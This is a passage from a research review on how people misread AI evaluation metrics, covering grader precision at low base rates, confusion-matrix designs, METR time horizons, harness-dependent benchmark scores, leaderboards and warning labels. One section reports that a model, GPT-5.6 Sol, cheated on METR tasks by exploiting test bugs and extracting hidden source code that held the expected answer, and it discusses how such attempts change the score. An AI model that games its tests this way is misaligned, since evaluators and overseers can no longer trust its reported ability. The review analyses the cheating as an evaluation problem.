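| 1% | 7.5% | 85% | 89.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 85% | 90.0% | 99.9% |

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial with made-up data, reports the same fall in precision, from 0.889 to 0.008. It also discusses the rule in the last column, a grader that never flags anything. This grader is right about every harmless answer, so its accuracy is 99.9% when one answer in 1,000 is harmful. A buyer who compared the two graders on accuracy alone would choose the one that never flags anything. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, but balanced accuracy does not show the fall in the other grader's precision.

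The top row shows how a vendor can mislead a customer without misreporting anything. The vendor tests the grader on a set in which half the answers are harmful, which provides enough harmful answers to measure how many the grader catches. The grader's precision on this set is 89%. The customer's users rarely get a harmful answer, so fewer than 1% of the flags the customer sees are correct.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that monitor for unethical behaviour, addresses this by using the formula above to report precision at a stated base rate. This helps as long as the labels are sound. Average agreement among its human annotators was only 0.469 on their original ratings, where 1 would be perfect. When failures are rare, a few disputed labels can substantially change the top row of a two-by-two table.

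Reviewers may not see precision at all. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) counted the metrics used in papers about binary classifiers. Accuracy was the most common at ICML, a machine learning conference, and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, where 55.8% and 61.3% of the relevant papers used it. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUC, the probability that the system scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which doesn't depend on the base rate. Every other metric appeared in less than a quarter of the papers. Buyers may also focus on accuracy. A practitioner who tested classifiers for a living told Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2019), in *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, that "Clients only ask for accuracy", but couldn't recall the formula for accuracy.

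### Base-rate neglect

People who are given the base rate may still give it too little weight when estimating a probability, a tendency called base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) notes that even physicians mistakenly give a test's sensitivity when asked how likely a positive result is to be right. For the grader, that would mean answering 80% instead of 0.8%. The mistake is understandable, since "how many harmful answers get a flag?" and "how many flags are harmful answers?" sound alike, and a dashboard often shows only the first figure.

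Mike and Hazzan (2022), in *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, asked 98 learners on introductory machine learning courses about an algorithm that detects photos of lions. The algorithm never misses a lion, but it also flags 5% of photos of other animals, and only one photo in 1,000 shows a lion. The learners had to say how likely a flagged photo was to show a lion, either by choosing one of six percentages or by answering that there was not enough data.

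In 1,000 photos, the algorithm flags the one lion and about 50 other animals, so about 2% of the flagged photos show a lion. Only 39% of the learners chose this answer. The most common wrong answer, chosen by 32%, was 95%, which is the share of photos without a lion that the algorithm correctly leaves unflagged. According to the paper's abstract, about one third of students failed, but 61% of this group were wrong.

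The 39% may overstate how many people understood the problem, because with seven options some may have guessed correctly. But more than half of those who chose the right answer justified it with Bayes' rule, the theorem behind the precision formula. Mike and Hazzan compare their result with a 1978 study that posed the same problem, as an open question about a disease, to 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals. Only 18% of them got it right.

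These were exam-style questions with no dashboard and no decision to make. But the learners had all the information they needed and were studying the subject at the time. A compliance officer reading a slide that lists "false positive rate: 5%" has less information.

### What each kind of explanation asks of the reviewer

A dashboard owner who wants reviewers to understand the grader's flags has several options, and each leaves the reviewer with different work to do.

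| Explanation | What it might look like for the grader | What the reviewer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal caution | "Harmful answers are rare, so most flags are false alarms." | Guess how far to discount a flag |
| Formula | The precision formula, with 80%, 10% and 0.1% | Put each rate in the right place and calculate |
| Natural frequencies | "Of 100,000 answers, 100 are harmful and the grader flags 80 of them. It also flags 9,990 harmless answers." | Add the flags and divide |
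| Redesigned table or flow chart | The same counts in boxes with plain labels | Find the right boxes and divide |

A caution is the easiest explanation to read, but it has to give the right error rate. For a grader with 90% accuracy, "This grader is wrong 10% of the time" is true, but it would lead many people to wrongly believe that nine in ten flags are correct.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, a 2026 experiment, tested a similar caution. It randomly assigned 175 university students to read that an AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was correct 80% of the time, or neither. The students then classified tissue samples for an invented rare disease. The researchers conclude that warning people about errors made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. This suggests that cautions can help, but the experiment studied people working alongside an AI,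 and it doesn't show that they could judge how likely a single flag was to be correct.

Words can also convey the base rate. Von Felten and colleagues argue for terms such as "rarely" and "very often", which require no arithmetic. In their study, 46 people recruited online used an AI adviser to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. They found that participants were worse at judging when to rely on the adviser if its training data contained too many dengue cases, and that this bias and people's own base-rate neglect reinforced each other. The study didn't compare verbal base rates with numbers, so it can't show that words work better. Words are also too coarse here. One harmful answer in 100 and one in 1,000 are both "rare", but the grader's precision is 7.5% at the first rate and 0.8% at the second.

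The formula gives an exact answer to anyone who can use it, and a shorter version uses odds. The grader flags 80% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by eight, from 1:999 to 8:999. This takes one multiplication, so people might find it easier than counts.

Counts seem to be easier to interpret correctly than odds. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a preregistered randomised trial from 2025, gave medical and psychology students problems in both formats. When asked how likely a single positive test was to be right, 36.2% answered correctly with counts (natural frequencies) and 21.6% with odds, out of 329 responses. The advantage was clear for medical students but not statistically significant for psychology students. The evidence is fairly strong, but it comes from medical tests rather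 than AI evaluations, and nearly two thirds of the answers were wrong even with counts.

To compare counts with percentages, Mike and Hazzan gave 153 other learners both the lion question and one about an algorithm that detects diseased tomato bushes. The tomato question used the same numbers but gave them as counts, with the algorithm flagging "5 out of 100 healthy bushes" and about 1 in 1,000 bushes diseased. On the tomato question, 58% answered correctly, compared with 50% on the lion question, a difference of 11 people.

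This was a weak test of natural frequencies. The two counts have different totals, 100 and 1,000, so the learner still has to put them on a common scale, a step that natural frequencies are meant to make unnecessary. The same people answered both questions, so one may have helped with the other. Mike and Hazzan think it did, because fewer people in the first group, 39%, answered the lion question correctly. But the two groups were different learners who weren't randomly assigned. If the groups were equally good at the question, the probability of a difference that large would be about 0.07, based on the published counts. Among undergraduates the rise was larger, from 39% to 62%. The paper gives a p-value of 0.00025 for this rise, apparently by treating the first group's rate as exact. An ordinary two-sample comparison gives about 0.015.

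Mike and Hazzan also cite an older experiment in which 56% of people solved the disease problem when it was stated in counts. The counts may not explain the whole difference from the earlier 18% at Harvard, because the participants were different, and the version with counts also stated that the people tested were a random sample and asked for an answer in the form "__ out of __".

### Redesigning the table

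Non-experts can struggle to read the two-by-two table, even though it already consists of counts. In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) first showed a standard confusion matrix to seven interviewees and 102 survey participants. All seven interviewees and 98% of the survey participants had trouble with the terms. One interviewee could not tell whether "positive" meant that the algorithm had labelled a defendant high risk or that the defendant had re-offended. About half of the survey participants also said they didn't know which direction to read the table in.

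The researchers then ran an online experiment with 483 adults in the United States who had never heard of a confusion matrix. The data came from COMPAS, an algorithm American courts use to predict whether defendants will re-offend. Each participant saw one of five randomly assigned displays and answered 11 questions with it in view. The paper reports how many more questions people answered correctly with each design.

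| Display | Compared with | Change in correct answers (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix with plain labels, such as "labeled high risk" | Standard matrix (6.65 correct) | +1.54 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | Matrix with plain labels (8.18 correct) | +0.73 |
| Bar chart with plain labels | Matrix with plain labels | +0.39, not significant |
| Tree diagram with plain labels | Matrix with plain labels | +0.02, not significant |

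Replacing the jargon made the largest difference and takes a dashboard owner almost no effort. For the grader, it would mean writing "harmless but flagged" instead of "false positive". Participants also rated the relabelled table easier to understand, giving it about 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.9 for the standard table.

The flow chart's advantage is less certain. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.4 questions, and the result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing three designs. Shen and colleagues suggest that the chart helped by showing people which direction to read the data in. It starts from the algorithm's label and leads to what the defendant did, which is the right direction for precision. But the tree diagram ran the same way and didn't help, so direction can't be the whole explanation. People who used the flow chart got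 more answers right than those who used the table, but didn't find it easier. Asking reviewers which design they prefer would therefore have missed its benefit.

The results by question type matter more for the grader. Plain labels helped most when people only had to find a number, such as how many high-risk defendants did not re-offend. The experiment also asked what percentage of the defendants labelled high risk did not re-offend, which amounts to asking for precision. Shen and colleagues grouped this question with three other comparison questions. On that group, plain labels raised scores by 0.23 points out of 4, which was not significant, and the flow chart raised them by 0.30. So labels may help a reviewer find the 80 and the 9,990 without helping much with calculating precision from them.

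The experiment also didn't test the hardest feature of the grader example, the rarity of failures, because re-offending is far more common than one case in a thousand. Its participants are still closer to non-technical reviewers than machine learning students are, and a dashboard could use the display unchanged. Later work has not gone much further. *MLMC* (2025) offers an interactive alternative to confusion matrices for comparing classifiers, but its usability study had only six users, all with a computer science background.

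### From the right number to the right decision

A reviewer who correctly calculates that the grader's precision is 0.8% may still not know whether to use the grader, and might reject a useful screening tool because the figure is so low. If the grader blocks every answer it flags, it blocks about 125 harmless answers for each harmful one. That is worthwhile if letting a harmful answer through is more than 125 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, which could well be true of instructions for making a weapon but is surely false of mild rudeness. If staff read the flagged answers instead, they find one harmful answer in every 126, compared with one in 1,000 if they picked answers at random.

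Using numbers to make a choice is also hard in itself. Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues asked 18 people about a classifier with an adjustable threshold. Some questions were factual, such as which threshold produced the most false positives. Others asked for the best threshold for a purpose such as detecting cancer cells, where missing a case is the error to avoid. Both sets used the same data and led to the same thresholds, but the researchers observed that participants spent considerable effort in the second set working out what a false positive was in each setting, for instance that it meant an intruder in a login system. The study had only two people for each combination of display and expertise, so it is useful for finding difficulties but not for measuring them.

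People may misjudge error rates for rare failures even when their arithmetic is good. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) ran a laboratory experiment on how much people would pay for a signal that warned of a bad event. Participants knew how likely the event was, but when it was unlikely, they did not lower their offers enough as false alarms became more costly. Neither their attitude to risk nor their skill at updating probabilities fully explained this. A rule of thumb that treats false alarms and misses as the same kind of error fitted the pattern best. For the grader, a change of ten percentage points in the false positive rate changes the number of false alarms by 9,990, while the same change in the true positive rate changes the number of harmful answers caught by ten. Somebody who treats the two rates alike will misjudge which improvement to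 ask a vendor for, even if they can calculate precision correctly.

The most promising result on decisions comes from telling people how often a system is right, instead of giving them rates from which they would have to work that out. Du, Huang and Yang (2019) gave operators in a simulated task different facts about an automated decision aid. Operators who learned how often its alerts and all-clears were right, or how often it was right overall, relied on it more appropriately and scored higher than those who learned its hit rate and correct-rejection rate (its sensitivity and specificity). Yet some clinicians ask for roughly those two rates in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 interview study, because they find that AUC doesn't always tell them what a system would mean in practice. Reviewers may be right that a metric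 is unhelpful and still ask for a replacement that isn't the best one for their decision.

A dashboard could show the grader's precision at the expected base rate, with the counts beside it. Someone has to estimate that base rate, and for harmful answers in live use the estimate may be little more than an informed guess. If the base rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.2%, precision could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%, and the dashboard should show that range.

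Precision still leaves out how bad each kind of error is. In *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, Hiranandani (2021) shows a person pairs of classifiers, asks which of each pair they prefer, and infers from their choices how they weigh false alarms against misses. He tried this in a small preliminary study framed around cancer diagnosis. The method measures preferences but doesn't check whether people understand the tables, so a reviewer who misreads "false positive" would get a metric that reproduces the misreading.

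## Caveats published with AI scores and leaderboards

Organisations that score AI systems already explain their scores, usually through caveats in a footnote, an FAQ or a blog post. Buyers, managers and policymakers read these scores for real purposes, so these cases resemble a dashboard review more closely than most of the experiments so far. But everyone can read the caveats, so there is no comparable group of readers who went without them. The published record can show which misreadings persist alongside a caveat, but not how many the caveat prevented.

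### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, maintains a widely shared chart of AI progress. It plots each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the metric, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

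1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times gives the task's length. Where reliable times are missing, METR uses estimates.
2. An AI agent, which is a model equipped with tools and left to work in steps, attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

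If h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / h)^β)

For a hypothetical agent with a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a 2-hour task, 50% on an 8-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. The task lengths are the times people need to complete them. The agent might finish the 8-hour task in one hour, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

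Many readers still mistake the horizon for how long an AI can work alone, which is easy to do because the horizon is given in hours. METR answers "No" to this question at the start of its FAQ.

An agent's odds of solving a particular task as long as its horizon can be far from even. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. It would be of no use to a buyer whose work resembles the tasks it never solved.

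### METR's note on the limits

METR (2026) published a note in January in which one of the original paper's main authors listed common misinterpretations and the method's limits. Several of the corrections concern conclusions a reviewer might well draw.

| A reader may conclude | Correction in the note |
|---|---|
| The AI can work alone for that long | The figure is the amount of human labour the AI can replace with a 50% success rate |
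| Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes | The 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| The horizon holds for other kinds of work | Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks |
| The AI can take over any shorter task | Some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more |
| Twice the horizon means twice the automation | The remaining failures will probably be more complex and take more labour to fix |

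The first correction takes one sentence, and a designer could draw the second on the chart. From the others, reviewers learn that the number doesn't answer their question, but they don't get one that does. Someone who needs 98% reliability would learn very little from the fitted curve, which passes 98% at tasks of about 10 minutes for the invented agent. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so its top and bottom can't be fitted separately. According to the METR note, an agent that improves on very hard tasks can even end up with a lower 80% horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

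The note's author still stands by the long-run trend, in which horizons doubled every six to seven months, and considers it more important than any model's exact horizon. According to the note, it matters little whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A reviewer comparing two products, however, would want to use the chart to judge such small differences.

### Misreading after the note

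Two weeks later, MIT Technology Review published Huckins's (2026) article about the chart, *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, in which a METR researcher expected the caveats to be stripped out. Some later coverage did omit caveats. In April, an AI-generated article on the site gentic.news, credited to Smith and a research desk, described the metric as how long a model can operate autonomously before it degrades or needs human help. In May, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, in the newsletter Faster, Please, introduced METR as a group that tests "how long" AI systems can autonomously handle difficult tasks, but it also mentioned that the hours were human hours and repeated METR's warning about noise.

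Other writers omitted a different part of the caveats, or omitted nothing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, republishes the scores on its page *METR Time Horizons*. The page describes them as the longest task a model can complete, although the description of the method further down the page correctly mentions the fitted curve. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) states that the horizon does not measure continuous runtime.

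This case shows that people misread the metric even though an explanation was available, but it does not measure the explanation's effect. Smith may never have opened the FAQ, and eWeek's staff might have understood the metric without it. Press coverage also misses people who read the caveats and quietly changed their minds. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign some reviewers to see the chart alone and others to see it with a one-line definition. A third group should get only a link to the FAQ, since people usually encounter these caveats through a link and many won't click it. The researchers would then ask all the reviewers how long the AI would take to do an 8-hour task and whether they would give it one.

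Where the caveat appears probably matters too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and that hovering over the model's dot reveals an interval from 5 to 66 hours. A manager who sees the chart on a slide can't reveal the interval this way. METR staff repeated the warning on Twitter, where David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

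Readers who know the definition and the interval can still misjudge distances on the chart. Its time axis is logarithmic, so going from 3 to 30 minutes covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI, so the first jump is much easier than the second. Fithian recommends reading horizons together with diagnostic plots. This is sensible advice for statisticians, but nobody appears to have tested whether such plots help managers.

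The conclusions people draw about the world may be even harder to correct. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists have used the chart to claim that human-level AI is close, people worried about safety have used it as evidence of catastrophe, and chief executives have changed strategy. All of them could define the metric correctly and still generalize from software tasks to entire jobs without justification. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes this argument about forecasts, using internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of the chart greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can complete in practice.

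METR has since changed the test as well as the caveats. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Such results give reviewers direct evidence about models' judgement, which caveats on the old chart could not provide.

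### One model with three horizons

Readers can't interpret some scores without knowing the scoring rule. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating, meaning exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids, than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's time horizon score depends on how the evaluator counts such attempts.

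| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

An invented example shows why the rule for scoring cheating matters so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator discards those five attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the first rule suggests a horizon shorter than this length and the other two suggest a longer one.

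Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and METR already warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It may be most useful to show reviewers the share of attempts that involved cheating alongside the time horizon. The standard rule counts a cheating attempt as a failure even if the model could have solved the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate the model's ability. A buyer who wants the work done honestly still has good reason to prefer that figure, and would also want to know how often the model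 cheats.

### One model with two benchmark scores

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raises a similar problem on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

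| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in both reasoning effort and harness. The harness adds 36 points when effort is held at maximum and 45 when it is held at high.

Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A buyer who will use those features may learn more from the Provider Adapter score, but a comparison between two models has to use the same harness for both.

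*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The two scores came from different harnesses, and TNW admits that it published the comparison itself without mentioning this. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, so the gap is 55 points instead of 92. The other fair comparison would run Sol on the harness behind Astra's 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published about five weeks before Astra's launch, had already argued that the official harness understated Sol's performance because it lacked retained reasoning and compression. Harnesses can also change the scores of other companies' models. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every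 level with a harness built by Nvidia.

ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day, so the explanation was available to journalists. That same day, Buntz (2026) included both conditions in the headline *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. ARC Prize now plans to put both results on its leaderboard with the conditions labelled. A label beside the score is probably harder to overlook than a paragraph lower on the page, but that is a guess until somebody compares the two placements.

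### Researchers who distrust leaderboards

Knowing the caveats may not stop people from using a leaderboard. *The Trust Paradox* reports that all eight researchers distrusted rankings but still used them as rough decision aids. One described a ranking as a "prior" that limited the search.

The paradox looks smaller given how little most participants knew about or used leaderboards. Five of the eight knew little or nothing about language model leaderboards before the interviews, and one had never checked a ranking. Only three described using a leaderboard to filter models, while seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted. So several participants may have used leaderboards too little for distrust to change what they did. The interviewer also showed everyone a visual guide to types of leaderboard, so people new to the subject may have formed some of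 their opinions during the conversation.

These findings rely on what participants said, as nobody observed them choosing a model. Participants also said they preferred leaderboards built on human votes to those built on fixed tests, partly because the votes come from real users' prompts. However, *Who Defines "Best"?* analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, including votes on mathematics questions with definite answers. On the mathematics questions, voters picked the correct answer 74% of the time when only one of the two was correct, and declared a winner 56% of the time when both were correct, perhaps because of style. These percentages are approximate because two language models judged which answers were correct, and the analysis kept only the cases on which they agreed.

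A trial would have to record which models people choose. Experimenters could randomly assign researchers to see no leaderboard, a leaderboard, or the same leaderboard with an explanation of its faults, then ask them to pick a model for a real task. If the last two groups chose the same models, the explanation would not have changed decisions, even if it made people more sceptical. The experimenters would also need to test the models on each task to check the ranking, because following a correct ranking isn't a mistake.

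### Letting users set the priorities

*Who Defines "Best"?* also presents an alternative leaderboard. Users select the categories of prompt that matter to them, give some of them double weight and see how the ranking changes, instead of reading a warning that the overall ranking may not suit their needs. They can view the prompts behind a score.

A small change in weights can change the winner. Suppose model A wins 60% of its mathematics comparisons and 48% of its language comparisons, while B wins 52% and 54%. With equal weights, A leads 54% to 53%. If a user doubles the weight on language, B leads 53.3% to 52%.

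Ten people with experience developing or evaluating AI tried the interface in 45-minute sessions. After a short tutorial, each chose one of ten models for a scenario, such as a customer service chatbot, while thinking aloud. Encouragingly, some participants made the adjustments a careful reviewer should make. One dismissed a 100% win rate because the sample was small, and another added related categories to get more data. A participant choosing a model for mathematics teaching removed topics too advanced for the students. The first two adjustments address small samples, a problem that many published caveats only mention.

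The participants' comments are harder to evaluate. One participant reported choosing with more confidence after reading examples, but confidence can rise without the choice improving. Another planned to set priorities and then show colleagues the resulting ranking to explain why a model was best for the team. That is a good use of the tool if the priorities are set first, but someone could also adjust the weights until their preferred model ranked first. The paper warns that user-defined rankings may reflect narrow objectives or an organisation's biases and are not inherently more reliable.

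The study had no comparison group and no correct choice of model, and a trial would need both. Researchers could give everyone the same scenario, randomly assign them to the ordinary leaderboard, a fixed table of category scores or the adjustable version, and test each chosen model on fresh tasks from that scenario. The fixed table matters because the benefit might come from seeing the categories rather than from setting the weights. The software could also log whether people changed their weights after seeing which model was winning.

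### Intervals on ranks

Some of the interviewed researchers wanted confidence intervals, so that they could tell real differences in rank from noise. The interval for the gap between two scores does this for a pair of models, and the rank intervals of Neuhof and Benjamini do it for a whole leaderboard. With first place as the best rank, each model's interval runs from

1 + the number of models significantly better than it

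to

the number of models − the number significantly worse than it.

How precisely models can be ranked depends on what the analyst treats as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini analyzed 15 models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Each model answered 100 questions in each of 57 subjects, with 100 wordings of the prompt, for a total of 570,000 answers. If each answer counts as one observation, even models in the middle of the table get a single rank. If each subject counts as one, the models' uncertainty intervals overlap, and three models could plausibly be fourth. The average gaps between models are the same in both analyses.

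The narrow intervals apply only to this fixed set of questions and prompts, while the wider ones allow for new subjects. A reviewer who plans to use a model on other material needs the wider ones, but a vendor could publish the narrow ones without misreporting anything. A narrow interval also doesn't show that a difference is large enough to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin, such as two percentage points, and treating models as different only when the evidence shows a larger gap.

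Rank intervals can also be misread. Suppose the tests show a significant difference between A and C, but not between B and either of them. A's interval is then first to second, B's is first to third and C's is second to third. A reader may see that the intervals for A and C overlap and conclude that the two are tied, even though A was significantly better.

Neuhof and Benjamini tested models, not readers, so it is unknown how often people would make this mistake. A trial could compare plain ranks, ranks with intervals, and a list that states which pairs of models the tests can distinguish. It should include both pairs that really differ and pairs that don't. If it used only close pairs, intervals that led reviewers to treat every model as equal would get a perfect score.

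## Warning labels and automated explanations, including wrong ones

Nearly all the explanations discussed so far were correct, because researchers or the publishers of the scores wrote them with some care. An organisation with hundreds of charts may have to rely on labels written in a hurry or generated by software, and some of those will be wrong. At least one experiment has measured how a wrong label affects people choosing between AI models.

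### Choosing between a fair model and a biased one

Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, showed American adults pairs of invented investment models. One model in each pair paid men and women the same return. The other had a higher average return but paid one gender more. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everyone and the biased model 40% to men and 80% to women. Participants saw each gender's returns, either as bars or in words, and picked a model to invest with without being told which one was biased.

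In the main experiment, 1,326 people each made this choice 48 times. Those who read the returns in words chose the fair model 49.8% of the time, compared with 34.8% for those who saw bars. Gaba and colleagues suggest that printed numbers make it easy to work out the gap between the genders, while bars draw attention to the largest value. In a second experiment, with 410 people and only two sizes of bias, the result slightly reversed, and people chose the fair model 41.0% of the time with words and 42.7% with bars. The researchers argue that this experiment covered too little of the range of bias to contradict the first. Even so, a dashboard owner shouldn't expect much from just replacing bars with a sentence.

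### Labels on the right model and on the wrong one

A third experiment, with 209 people in the analysis, added the label "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" to some of the bar charts. The fair model returned 50% to everyone. The biased model returned 55% to one gender and 65% to the other, or 35% and 85% in the severe version, and it favoured men as often as women. Half the participants invested for themselves and half for a client of unknown gender. Each participant saw, in random order, some charts without the label, some with it above the biased model and some with it above the fair model.

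| Label | Share choosing the fair model |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| On the biased model (correct) | 54.2% |
| On the fair model (false) | 25.4% |

The effect of the false label is more surprising, because participants could have seen that the label was wrong by comparing the fair model's two bars, which were the same height. Some may have assumed that the label came from someone who knew more about the model than the chart showed, which would also be a reasonable assumption on a real dashboard. Whatever their reasons, participants partly followed the label, which isn't the same as getting better at telling fair models from biased ones.

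The significance tests in the paper exaggerate how certain these figures are. Gaba and colleagues appear to have run them on thousands of percentages generated by resampling the participants, so more resampling would have made the results look stronger without adding any people. A cautious alternative is to treat each condition as if it had 209 different people who made one choice each. The 95% intervals would then be about 9 points either way, and both labels would still have an effect.

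### How often a label has to be right

The correct label raised the share choosing the fair model by 16.2 points, and the false label lowered it by 12.6. If p is the proportion of labels that are correct, labels help on average when

16.2 × p − 12.6 × (1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be greater than 12.6/28.8, or about 44%.

This threshold is low, since labels that were wrong slightly more often than right could still meet it. But the average benefit just above the threshold is tiny. If 60% of labels were correct, they would raise the share of people choosing the fair model by 4.7 points, and if 90% were correct, by 13.3 points. The threshold is also uncertain, and could be anywhere from about 16% to 71% on the same cautious assumption of one choice per person.

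The calculation also gives equal weight to shifting a reviewer's judgment in the wrong direction and shifting it equally far in the right one. A false label on a sound model can lose a vendor a contract and leave the buyer with a worse product. If shifts in the wrong direction counted three times as much, about 70% of labels would have to be correct for labeling to do more good than harm.

"Helping" here means moving people towards the fair model, but choosing the biased one was not an error. It had the higher average return, and in the mild version both genders got more from it than from the fair model, so participants who followed the correct label in that case chose a model that was worse for everyone. Participants couldn't tell this from the label, because it used the same sentence for a gap of 10 points and a gap of 50. The percentages pool both versions, so they don't show how many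 people the label moved in each. The choices had no financial consequences for the participants.

Every pair in the experiment contained one biased model, so there was always something to label. A real dashboard also has displays that need no label. If a reviewer compares two fair models and one carries a false label, the reviewer can't choose a biased model but may reject a good product because of the label. The break-even figure leaves out this case because the experiment didn't include it. The experiment also doesn't show how reviewers would treat labels after discovering that several were false.

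### Software that finds and explains faults

Software can now produce such labels without a person looking at the chart. *MisVisFix* (Das and Mueller, 2025) describes a system that takes an image of a chart and uses a language model, Claude 3.7, to extract the data. Claude and a second model, GPT-4.5, then check the chart against a list of 74 known problems, from truncated axes to missing titles. The system sorts the problems by severity, explains each one and highlights where it occurs. It also writes code to redraw the chart, and the user can ask for changes in a chat window. The analysis takes two to three minutes.

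In a test on 450 charts, the tool found 98% of the problems present, and 94% of the problems it reported were real. Its redrawn charts fixed 82.5% of the problems it had identified. However, the test may have been easier than real use. The 360 misleading charts came from an existing research collection in which some images are labelled with their fault or show a corrected chart beside the misleading one, and Das and Mueller do not mention removing these images.

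Redrawing a chart can also introduce errors. If the software misreads a value, the new chart will look sound but show a false number, which is harder for a reviewer to notice than a misleading display of correct numbers. Das and Mueller let users upload the original data when extraction fails. A dashboard owner has that data and should probably upload it every time.

Five visualisation experts tried the system and rated its detection at 8.5 out of 10. One objected that the software treated starting a chart above zero as a fault, although financial charts sometimes do this on purpose. The final evaluation included no novices and didn't measure whether anyone judged the data better afterwards.

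### Measured errors

In *Is this chart lying to me?*, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) provide a more demanding test of detection. They built a benchmark called Misviz from 2,604 real charts, which they labelled for 12 kinds of fault. They removed images that named the fault or showed a correction. They then gave AI models each chart and definitions of the faults, and asked which faults the chart had.

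OpenAI's GPT-4.1 flagged 94% of the misleading charts and, judging from the published scores, about 39% of the accurate ones. OpenAI's o3 flagged 90% of the misleading charts and about 32% of the accurate ones. As with the grader that flagged harmful answers, the share of flags that are correct depends on the share of charts that are misleading. That share was about 69% in the test set and is presumably much lower on most dashboards.

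| Share of charts that mislead | GPT-4.1's flags that are correct | o3's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 69% (test set) | 84.5% | 86.6% |
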